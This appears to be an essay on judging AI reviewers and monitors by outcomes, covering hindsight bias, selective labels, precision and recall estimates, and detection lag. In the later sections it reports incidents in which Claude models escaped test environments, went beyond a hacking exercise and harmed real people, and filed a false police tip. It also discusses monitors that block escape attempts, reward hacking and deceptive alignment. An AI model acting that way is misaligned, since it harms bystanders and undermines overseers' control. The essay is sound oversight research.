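Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking graders to disregard an outcome does little to remove its influence, so it is safer not to tell them the outcome. Graders can work from the uneditable record that the company keeps of each forecast, as long as it contains everything the reviewer saw, including the test results and the project's instructions.

In December, someone who won't do any grading picks the files for every approval that led to an outage and, as when checking resolvers, for a random sample of the others. If graders received only failures, they would know how each decision turned out before opening the file. They would also know if the file name contained an incident number.

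Two graders each estimate the chance that the approval was sound. One, chosen at random, reads only the sealed file, and the other also learns the outcome. One person shouldn't give both grades, because someone who has heard about the outage can't forget it, and someone who grades first without knowing the outcome may repeat that grade after learning it, as many of Baron and Hershey's students said they did.

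Suppose blind graders put the chance that an approval was sound at 80 percent for each of 50 approvals that led to outages, and informed graders put it at 35 percent. At the rates above, learning of the outage should have lowered the estimate to 50 percent. The other 15 points of the drop are an estimate of the bias. The company should make the same comparison for approvals that turned out well, because graders can also give too much credit for luck. If the blind estimate for those approvals were also 80 percent, an informed estimate of 95 percent would be about 12 points too high.

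The company can estimate the 5 and 20 percent rates from earlier approvals that other people graded blind. Those graders will have mistaken some unsound approvals for sound ones and vice versa, which makes the two rates look closer together than they are. The company will then underestimate the proper drop and overestimate the bias.

Sometimes the informed grader points to a real defect that the blind grader missed. To find out whether a reviewer should have seen it, the company can put the same defect into several other changes and count how many careful readers notice it without a hint. If only one in ten does, the company has more reason to improve its tests than to mark down the reviewer.

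An AI grader makes it easier to compare grades given with and without the outcome, because the same model can grade the file both ways in separate sessions without remembering the first grade. But if the model's training data included reports of the event, removing the outcome from the file doesn't guarantee that the model is unaware of it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites research that found limits to how well models can simulate not knowing about events that happened before their training ended.

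### Do AI judges have the same biases?

Direct tests are scarce. The closest is *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which found no earlier measurements of the effect it studied. It covers agents that write themselves a lesson after each task. In 256 artificial settings, a previous run had used either the more reliable or the less reliable of two tools, and the researchers assigned its success or failure independently of that choice. A model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool. When the lesson-writing instructions included three sentences about judging the quality of the decision, the share of sessions that chose the less reliable tool after an unlucky failure fell to 7.5 percent. The experiment tests how a model learns from its own luck, which is a related but different task from grading somebody else's approval.

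Hindsight bias has been studied somewhat more. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) included it in a large set of tests, and Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which learning the outcome shifted models' comparisons of patients' medical histories. Jhang also asked 2026 models for a probability before revealing the outcome, then disclosed it and asked them to reconstruct their prediction, both with and without an instruction to set the outcome aside. This design would suit AI overseers, but Jhang used everyday situations with no decision to grade.

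AI judges may also overlook errors in reasoning and check only whether the final result is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as "fallacy oversight". Such a judge would give full marks to an approval that was right by luck.

The best evidence on how AI judges handle information about a verdict comes from experiments with false hints. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could run code and query databases to check an agent's work. The researchers added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it failed, if the judge had originally passed it, or that it succeeded, if the judge had failed it. The false sentence overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still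 failed the agent.

For the two Claude models in the test, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert in 67 to 75 percent of the harmful reversals. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make judges condemn good work than approve bad work. If they react similarly to outages, they will be too harsh on reviewers who were unlucky.

An actual outage is harder to handle than a false hint, because it deserves some weight. Brown and colleagues' results show how hard it is to get the balance right. Adding one line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts it reversed from 18 to 5 percent, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts it corrected from 30 to 12 percent.

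Even a bare number can influence a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score below 4. The researchers picked that earlier score at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. The average effect was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. On one combination of model and task, the researchers also tried warning the model to disregard the note and having it reason step by step, but neither reduced the effect. A warning did improve accuracy in a separate test, where judges sorted a company's data into categories.

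These experiments used older models than the best of late 2026. But Brown and colleagues found no tendency for more capable judges to resist the problem better, so a company shouldn't assume that a newer judge is free of it. The company would learn more from running the sealed-file comparison on its own judge than from any of these studies.

### A grader that sees the patient's future

In May 2026, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues published *CLR-voyance*, a medical system that uses retrospective grading on a large scale, both to train a model and to score it. They took hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a large research collection of patient records, and cut each one at a random point, usually near the middle. The model being trained saw only the events before the cut, while the grader, another language model, saw the whole stay.

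The grader first writes a question that a doctor could answer from the past alone, for example whether a patient's antibiotic dose should change. It also writes a reference answer, which at least one later event in the record must support. It then writes a rubric for that patient, a list of pass-or-fail criteria with weights from −10 to 10. Negative weights are for unsafe advice. The trained model answers the question without seeing the rubric, and the grader marks which criteria the answer meets. The reward is

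r = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

with any result below 0 counted as 0. Suppose the rubric gives 10 points for lowering the dose, 5 for repeating a kidney test and 5 for checking the drug's level in the blood, and takes away 8 for adding a drug that could damage the kidneys. An answer that lowers the dose and repeats the kidney test, but also adds the harmful drug, gets (10 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.35. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and those with above-average rewards become more likely.

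The researchers used the same formula to score models on 7,927 hospital stays kept out of training. CLR-voyance-8B, a small model built on Qwen3-8B, scored 84.91 percent, compared with 77.83 percent for OpenAI's much larger 2025 model, GPT-5. The original Qwen3-8B scored 75.28 percent. Training on the rubrics raised its score to only 77.95 percent, and the rest of the gain came after the researchers merged the trained model's weights with the original's.

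A model trained to satisfy a grader should do well when the same grader evaluates it, so the checks by physicians are more informative. In blind comparisons, two orthopedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 in 85.6 percent of spine cases. Two family doctors preferred it in 48.0 percent of obesity cases, which is no better than a tie. CLR-voyance's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5. The surgeons valued an exhaustive list, while the family doctors objected to the cost of so many tests. The physicians and the grader agreed on 76.7 percent of individual criteria, or 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

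Nagar and colleagues left out every patient who died or returned to the hospital within two years, so that the later record would show successful care. The grader is therefore never used on a decision that was followed by death or readmission in that period. Their description of the reward as "anchored in true causal outcomes" is too strong.

Keeping only the cases that turned out well does not remove all the bad decisions. At the rates in the approval example, it raises the share of sound decisions from 90 to 91 percent. The rates for hospital care will be different, but many patients recover despite a mistake, and others die after excellent care because they were very ill. Selecting everything done for the survivors as examples of good care therefore introduces outcome bias into the data.

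The reward mostly measures agreement with the care team. If the doctors ordered an unnecessary scan, the rubric may give points for recommending it, and a model that recommends something better may lose them. CLR-voyance's largest leads over GPT-5 were on questions about procedures (8.0 points) and decisions under uncertainty (7.6 points), where Nagar and colleagues say the right answer depends most directly on what happened next, including what the team did. Its smallest lead, 2.7 points, was on diagnosis, where the later record can provide a real check because a laboratory result may confirm an early suspicion whatever the doctors chose to do.

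The rubric may also contain hindsight bias. A grader that knows a patient later developed an infection can easily write a criterion that rewards mentioning infection, even if nothing pointed to it at the time. The physicians reviewed the rubrics for 230 cases, rejected none of the questions, and found 89 percent of the criteria relevant, but a relevant criterion can still be unfair to someone who saw only the past. The researchers have already separated the past from the future, so they could have a second grader write a rubric from the past alone. They could then ask physicians, without telling them which grader wrote which criteria, whether a good doctor could have met each one at the time.

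Removing hindsight from the rubric would make the grading fairer, but researchers still couldn't tell which treatment works better. To find out, they would have to add the patients who died or were readmitted back into the analysis and estimate what would have happened to them under different care.

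## Outcomes that the judgment itself hides or changes

Records of AI oversight show what followed a decision, but not what would have followed a different one. Suppose a company runs AI agents that send emails and change databases, and a monitor, a second AI system, checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. If the monitor blocks an email, nobody learns whether the email would have done harm. If it only warns the agent, the agent may do something else, and nobody sees what the original plan would have done. Even an allowed action may fail because of a fault in another system. Because of these problems, some people consider outcomes too confounded to score an overseer.

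### Forecasts that change what they predict

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously. He gives those customers better service. If every customer tips 20 percent after good service and 10 percent after poor service, all his forecasts will come true, even if he makes them by tossing a coin.

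The waiter could test himself by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. If the tips depend only on the service, his forecasts are worthless. But if he can spot generous customers, the experiment will cost him money, and Einhorn and Hogarth are not sure that people who understand the problem would choose to run it.

Managers who trust a coding model can make the waiter's mistake by giving it the clearest tasks and the most experienced reviewers, then taking its low rate of outages as proof that they were right to trust it. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of such situations that also covered missing outcomes, like those of the personnel manager's rejected applicants. They found that people learn to be overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. A high success rate can be enough to cause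 this, because even a reviewer who approves everything will then usually be right.

A warning can make a good forecast look wrong by leading people to prevent the outcome. Suppose a monitor warns that a change to the payment system will probably cause an outage, so a programmer adds a safeguard and no outage follows. Someone who scores the monitor on the outcome will count the warning as a false alarm. Excluding every warning that people acted on doesn't solve this, because it leaves only the warnings they found least convincing. It is better to record a conditional forecast, such as "if the company merges this version unaltered, there is a 60 percent chance of an outage", and then test it by running the unaltered version on a copy of the system.

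### Selective labels

Researchers call outcomes selective labels when a decision determines whether anyone sees them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose accuracy was checked only in patients sent for a definitive test.

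The problem affects some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small lender that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The lender could use repayment records to see who was right about loans that the officers had approved but the AI would have refused. Loans that the officers had refused but the AI would have approved were never made, so they had no repayment records.

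Collecting more cases with visible outcomes, however many, doesn't show how accurate a forecaster is on the cases whose outcomes are hidden. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which outcomes are visible for only a quarter of the cases, and half of those outcomes are good and half are bad. One forecaster always predicts a good outcome and another always predicts a bad one, so each is right on half of the visible cases. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first forecaster is right 87.5 percent of the time overall and the second 12.5 percent. If they are all bad, the figures are reversed.

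Training on the visible cases alone can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model's only adjustable number to the highest value allowed, because rejected cases never provide evidence against it. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar problem in people, the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager gives up a new process after one bad result and so never learns that the result was unusual.

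### What lenient judges reveal

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Researchers can use this to recover part of the missing information.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 do. To test an algorithm, researchers have it pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as jailed. This leaves 800 people, as many as the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge released all of them, the researchers know which ones committed a crime. If 100 of them did, the algorithm chose its 100 extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

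Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used random assignment of this kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a large study of bail. In one simulation, decisions based on an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The simulated gains extended to violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time, which matters because judges may have goals other than preventing crime in general. In later work, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

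These results depend on several assumptions. The lenient and strict judges must receive similar defendants, and they will not if a court sends difficult cases to a particular judge. D'Amour adds that the outcome must depend only on the decision, not on who made it or what happened in other cases. A judge who releases people with a stern lecture or strict conditions might violate this assumption. The comparison also provides no outcomes for the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Both of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated gains require releasing some people whom judges had jailed. The case for the algorithm is strong, but the exact percentages rest partly on estimates of what those people would have done, so they are less certain than they look.

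### Scoring a monitor that blocks 200 actions

Unlike a court, a company can often examine what it stopped. Suppose its monitor checks 10,000 actions, blocks 200 and allows the other 9,800, of which 49 prove harmful. The company wants to know the monitor's precision (the share of blocked actions that were harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful actions that it blocked).

We can learn almost nothing about either from the 49 failures alone. Recall could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 200 blocked actions was harmful, to 200 / 249, or about 80 percent, if all of them were.

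So the company draws 20 of the 200 blocked actions at random and investigates each fully or runs it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no damage. Eight prove harmful. The estimated precision is

8 / 20 = 40%.

Since the sample was random, the company can apply this rate to all 200 blocked actions, which gives about 80 harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
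| Blocked | about 80 | about 120 | 200 |
| Allowed | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| All actions | about 129 | about 9,871 | 10,000 |

The estimated recall is

80 / (80 + 49) = 62%.

Because the sample has only 20 cases, the 95 percent interval for precision is wide, from about 19 to 64 percent. If the true share were below 19 percent, the sample would contain eight or more harmful actions less than 2.5 percent of the time. If it were above 64 percent, the sample would contain eight or fewer less than 2.5 percent of the time. The company gets the interval for recall by repeating the calculation with each end of this range. At 19 percent, about 38 blocked actions were harmful, and recall is 38 / (38 + 49) = 44 percent. At 64 percent, about 128 were harmful, and recall is 128 / (128 + 49) = 72 percent.

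Even with this uncertainty, the monitor is much better than chance. Only about 1.3 percent of all actions were harmful, so a monitor that blocked 200 at random would have stopped two or three harmful ones.

The interval for recall covers only the uncertainty from sampling the blocked actions. It assumes that every harmful action the monitor allowed has been found. If another 49 went unnoticed, recall is 80 / 178, or 45 percent, and investigating more blocked actions would never reveal the error. The company also needs to search for harm among the allowed actions.

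An investigation is more reliable for some actions than for others. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that occur only if someone accepts the case. A bug in a blocked code change exists whether or not anyone merges the change, so testing the code in a sandbox can expose it. But when a misleading email is blocked, the customer never receives it, so investigators can only give an opinion on whether the customer would have believed it. They should form that opinion without knowing the monitor's verdict.

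### Choosing among the remedies

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of blocked cases, because those are the cases whose outcomes the decision hid. It is also the only remedy described here that estimates precision without assuming anything about how the monitor or its users behave. Its drawback is the cost of each investigation.

Randomly assigning cases to reviewers takes less work, because the company only has to compare the outcomes of the actions each reviewer allowed, without investigating any blocked ones. Suppose two reviewers each receive 5,000 actions at random. The lenient one blocks 50, and 40 of the allowed actions prove harmful. The strict one blocks 150, and 20 of the allowed actions prove harmful. Both received about the same number of harmful actions, so the strict reviewer must have blocked about 20 more of them. The other 80 extra blocks stopped harmless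 actions. If one harmful action does the company more harm than four needless blocks, the strict reviewer is the better choice. With so few harmful actions, though, the true difference could easily be anywhere from 5 to 35.

The comparison doesn't show how many harmful actions the two reviewers blocked in total, so it can't give the precision or recall of either. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved the general result, which D'Amour explains. A randomized trial can identify the difference in accuracy between two ways of making decisions if both are in use. If one is an AI system whose decisions nobody carries out, the trial can give only a range, because the system would have approved some cases that people refused, and the outcomes of those approvals are unknown.

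Weighting corrects for a sample that isn't evenly drawn. Suppose the monitor gave 50 of the 200 blocked actions a high risk score and the other 150 a lower one. The company investigates ten from each group and finds seven harmful actions among those with high scores and two among those with lower scores. Each high-scoring action in the sample represents five blocked actions, and each lower-scoring one represents 15. The estimated number of harmful actions is

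7 × 5 + 2 × 15 = 65,

or 32.5 percent of the 200. Without the weights, the company would have calculated 9 / 20 and reported a precision of 45 percent.

These weights are reliable because the company set the sampling rates itself. Analysts who have only past decisions must estimate how likely each outcome was to be visible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only by assuming that missing outcomes are like visible ones among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of having a visible outcome. The first assumption fails if a reviewer blocks an action because of something that wasn't logged. The second fails if the monitor blocks every attempt to delete a database, because there are then no visible outcomes of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning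 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

Analysts can instead state how much the hidden cases might differ from the visible ones and report a range. In Mansouri's method, the odds of an outcome may differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and visible cases with the same recorded features. If half of the visible cases are harmful and Γ is 2, then between one-third and two-thirds of similar hidden cases may be harmful. A limit of 2 would usually be too low for a good monitor. In the example of the 10,000 actions, the odds of harm were about 130 times as high among blocked actions as among allowed ones. Unless the recorded features account for nearly all of that difference, the range would exclude the true rate of harm.

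Mansouri also shows how to choose the cases to investigate so that a given budget narrows the range as much as possible. The method favors cases whose outcomes are very uncertain, would change the measured loss a great deal, and are cheap to find out. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was already known, Mansouri hid some of the results and then recovered about 16 percent of them. Choosing them by this method removed a median of 61 percent of the ambiguity, compared with 16 percent for a random choice. Mansouri's measure concerns the worst losses, so a company that wants to know a monitor's ordinary precision should still set aside part of its budget for a random sample.

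Comparison groups are most useful when a judgment changes behavior. Suppose some departments adopt the monitor and their outages fall from 12 to 7 per 1,000 changes, while outages in the other departments fall from 11 to 9. The estimated benefit is 5 − 2 = 3 fewer outages per 1,000 changes, if all the departments would otherwise have improved equally. That assumption is probably wrong if managers gave the monitor first to departments that had just had an unusually bad month, because outages there would have fallen anyway. Choosing the departments at random avoids this problem. The company can also record the monitor's verdicts for a while without showing them to anyone, so that they can't influence the outcomes. Existing reviewers will still hide some outcomes by blocking actions themselves.

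### Actions that nobody may release

The simplest way to learn about blocked actions would be to let some of them through at random. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* analyzes when a decision maker should accept cases partly to learn from their outcomes. In the simplest version of the problem, the best policy accepts more cases at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. This approach can make sense for a lender that risks its own money on small loans. It can't justify letting an agent send customers' card numbers to a stranger, because the customers would bear the harm and never agreed to the experiment.

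A company may reasonably release a few actions that are easy to undo, affect only its own staff and have a person watching, such as moving files between internal folders. But the results are weak evidence about dangerous actions, where the monitor matters most. The same conflict arose in the UK advice trial, where a filter replaced messages that the grader had flagged. For dangerous actions, a company has to rely on sandboxes and expert opinion.

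Doctors who predict recovery from brain injury have the same difficulty, because treatment decisions can prevent anyone from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores models in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' opinions of what would have happened and treats them as imperfect guesses. A company could make the same distinction. If sandbox tests demonstrated harm from five of the eight harmful actions, and the other three were counted as harmful only because investigators thought so, the company should report a precision of 25 percent on demonstrated harm and 40 percent with the investigators' opinions included.

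### When many people and systems contributed

Suppose a coding model writes a faulty line, Copilot and a human reviewer both approve it, the tests don't cover it, and the payment system goes down. If either reviewer could have stopped the change by objecting, the faulty line and both approvals were all necessary for the outage. But the company can't conclude from this one event that Copilot was, say, 30 percent responsible.

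The records may also attribute a decision to the wrong party. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a bail case in which the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. Treating every detention as the judge's decision overlooks the defendants who couldn't pay. Similarly, if an incident log lists "the reviewer" as responsible, it should also record whether the reviewer saw the final version and had the power to stop it.

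D'Amour points out that analysts can apply an AI system to old cases, but can't find out what a loan officer would have decided under different conditions. The company can therefore give the faulty change to the same version of Copilot 100 times, with the same information as before. If Copilot objects 70 times, the original approval was unlucky, and a second run might have prevented the outage. If it never objects, it consistently misses this fault, and more runs won't help.

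To measure how much each safeguard contributes in general, the company can vary them independently. Suppose it randomly assigns low-risk changes to four groups and counts the failures per 1,000 changes:

| | No human review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 | 10 |
| Monitor | 8 | 6 |

The monitor prevents 12 failures per 1,000 changes when nobody else reviews the changes, but only 4 when people also review them, because the monitor and the reviewers often catch the same faults. A company that already has human reviewers should use the second figure when deciding whether to keep the monitor.

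If the company needs to divide the credit, it can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each safeguard's effect over the possible orders of adding the safeguards. This gives the monitor (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 and human review (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, which add up to the 14 failures that the two prevent together. The rule is a fair convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the company removed one of them. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of anything the company kept the same throughout, such as tests that every change went through.

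## How many outcomes are needed and how long they take

A company that investigates its blocked actions and assigns its reviewers at random can still learn very little if it sees too few failures, or if it hears about them only after it has replaced the reviewer.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions without deleting any customer data. It may be perfectly safe, or it may have been lucky. If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The company can look for the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

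e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a company that finds no harm in 1,000 actions can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 1,000. To lower that bound to one in ten million, it needs about 30 million actions without harm. An agent that takes 20 actions a day would need about 4,100 years to reach that total, but a widely used one that takes a million a day would need a month.

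Even a safe agent can easily fail this test. An agent that causes harm once in 30 million actions, a third of the target rate, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 30 million actions without an incident. A single incident raises the number of actions needed to about 47 million. If the logs reveal only half of all incidents, the company needs twice as many actions.

The actions also have to be independent. If 30 million actions come from 1,000 customers, and the agent fails only with certain customers' software, the company has effectively tested 1,000 cases. It can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar customers have software that causes the failure.

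### How many miles make a safe car?

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

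That is the easiest case. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same fleet. Measuring more common events takes far less driving. To show that the cars crash no more often than people do, the fleet would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Ten years later, Waymo (2026) reports over 220 million miles without a human driver, with more than 4 million added each week. Its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence, and it took fewer than the 11 billion miles because the difference is much larger than 20 percent. But Waymo collected this evidence by operating the cars on public roads,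 so it could not have informed the first decision to release them.

Small samples are still a problem. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles without a serious crash, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. But average drivers would also go that far without a serious crash about 30 percent of the time. Waymo's evidence for Atlanta comes from airbag deployments and injuries of any kind, which happen more often.

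*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineering mailing list, objects that the 2016 calculation ignores everything except the miles. Nobody builds a car without other reasons to think it safe, so its author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that an AI agent lacks a certain fault, and that the fault would cause harm once in 100,000 actions. An agent with the fault has a 5 percent chance of 300,000 clean actions. After such a record, the chance that the agent lacks the fault is

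0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 99.4%.

This is a fair point and shows how a modest record can be useful, but the answer depends on the 90 percent, which has to come from design work or testing. The best case in the message is also one where nothing changes, so all the past evidence stays relevant. AI companies are seldom in that case, because they replace their models every few months.

### One in five, or one in 120 million

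Recent incidents at Anthropic show how much a failure rate depends on what the company counts. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three in which a model had got out of the testing environment. That is one session in 47,000, but with only three cases the true rate could plausibly be from one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

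Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then added a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work. The wider search found no other incidents as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million transcripts. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, so they are hardly independent.

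At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. These runs are much better evidence of how an agent behaves with internet access and without those safeguards than the 481 million transcripts are.

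### Telling two reviewers apart

Most companies don't need to bound a risk at one in ten million. They need to know which of two reviewers is better, and this takes fewer outcomes. Suppose 1 percent of one reviewer's approvals turn out badly and 2 percent of the other's. The standard formula for the number of approvals needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

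The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test that finds a difference between equally good reviewers 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the real difference. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 2,300. If each reviewer approves 20 changes a day and the company follows each change for 90 days, the last outcome arrives after about 206 days.

| Bad approvals | Approvals needed from each | Days to collect them | Days until the last outcome |
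|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 14 | 104 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 116 | 206 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 1,174 | 1,264 |

A bigger company can shorten only part of this wait. At 500 approvals a day, it would collect 2,300 in less than a week, but the last outcome would still arrive 90 days later. By then the developer may have released a new version of the reviewer. The incidents at Anthropic raise the same problem. According to SecurityWeek, the company says this kind of behavior has changed considerably in the models it has trained since.

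When the reviewer is an AI system, the company can avoid much of the delay by giving it last year's changes, with only the information available at the time, and scoring its verdicts against outcomes already on record. A new version of the reviewer can go through the same 2,300 changes in an afternoon. This works less well for public code, because the reviewer may have seen the later fixes in its training data. The old records also contain no outcomes for changes that an earlier reviewer blocked. Still, for ordinary code review, I expect the claim that outcomes arrive too late to be the weakest part of the objection.

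### Failures that nobody has found yet

The 206 days include no delay between a failure and its discovery. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic* (2026) says that the test's instructions forbade logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on 8 October, according to Anthropic.

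Anyone who had judged that test safe and checked after 60 days would have scored the judgment as correct. The delay between an event and its discovery, called the detection lag, can be much longer than 72 days. The fourth of Anthropic's hacking incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it. Staff found it only in August, after they noticed a set of overlooked transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

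Detection lag also increases the number of outcomes needed. If only 60 percent of bad approvals are discovered within 90 days, reviewers with true rates of 1 and 2 percent will appear to have rates of 0.6 and 1.2 percent. Telling them apart then takes about 3,900 approvals each instead of 2,300. At 20 approvals a day, the wait grows from 206 days to 284.

A company that has followed older cases for longer can use them to correct its estimate of the failure rate. If 12 failures have come to light after 90 days, and 60 percent of failures usually come to light by then, the true number is probably about 20. The correction fails if new failures are harder to spot than old ones, and it leaves out any that nobody ever finds.

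Faster detection helps more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. This cuts the detection lag to almost nothing for the attempts it recognizes. As with other blocked actions, the company should still investigate a sample of these attempts.

### Do people notice failures in time?

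Researchers disagree about how much these delays matter. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it is hard to train AI on results that take a long time to measure, such as whether a business strategy made money. There are few such results, and collecting them takes serial time, which more computers can't shorten. A company can try 10,000 strategies at once for a year, but ten year-long rounds that each build on the last one's results take ten years.

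Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that people notice most failures eventually. A company with a bad head of marketing will see that it isn't getting new customers, and programmers complain about code written to cheat a test because it doesn't work. Byrnes also doubts that an AI system needs long-run training to do long-run work, since people reached the moon without practicing on earlier moon landings.

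The two are closer on oversight than this suggests. Byrnes makes an exception for work where failure is distant and catastrophic, such as bridge design and alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Byrnes's point is persuasive for an ordinary code change, because users will complain about a broken payment system. The false tip is a harder case because no one outside Anthropic, including the police, noticed it. The company found it only by going through its own logs.

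A second dispute is about failures that stay hidden. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, argues that the usual engineering cycle (build something, see what goes wrong, fix it) breaks down when nobody can see what went wrong. More rounds then remove only the visible problems.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2022 that feedback in alignment is easier to get than others had claimed. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model games its score, in the lab before it became dangerous. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to pursue other goals later. If it became a real problem, he thought there was an over 50 percent chance that researchers could study it in advance. He also recommended methods, such as tools for understanding a model's internal workings, that researchers can test on today's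 models and that have no particular reason to fail just when the stakes become catastrophic.

Christiano granted that deception might not appear in the laboratory and might be impossible to study in use. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well laboratory results apply outside it, which a record of ordinary outcomes can't settle. Wentworth is right that such a record leaves out whatever nobody noticed, but a company can measure part of what it misses by planting faults. If it hides 100 harmless faults in its systems and staff find 70 within 90 days, it can estimate that they miss about 30% of similar real faults in that time. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of fault that the company didn't think to plant.

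### Harm that can't be undone

A company can learn from a failed payment because it can repair the system and try again. If an AI agent permanently destroys a hospital's records, or if people lose control of a powerful AI system, the outcome may arrive too late to improve anything.

A clean record also provides less reassurance here than its size suggests. Suppose a company plans to let an agent take N more actions and wants the total chance of an irreversible disaster to stay below 1 percent. The chance per action must then be below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes

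3 / (0.01/N) = 300N

clean actions. The agent would already have to have acted safely 300 times as often as the company plans to use it. No new system has such a record, and a company that used a system without knowing the risk in order to build one would be running the very risk it wanted to rule out.

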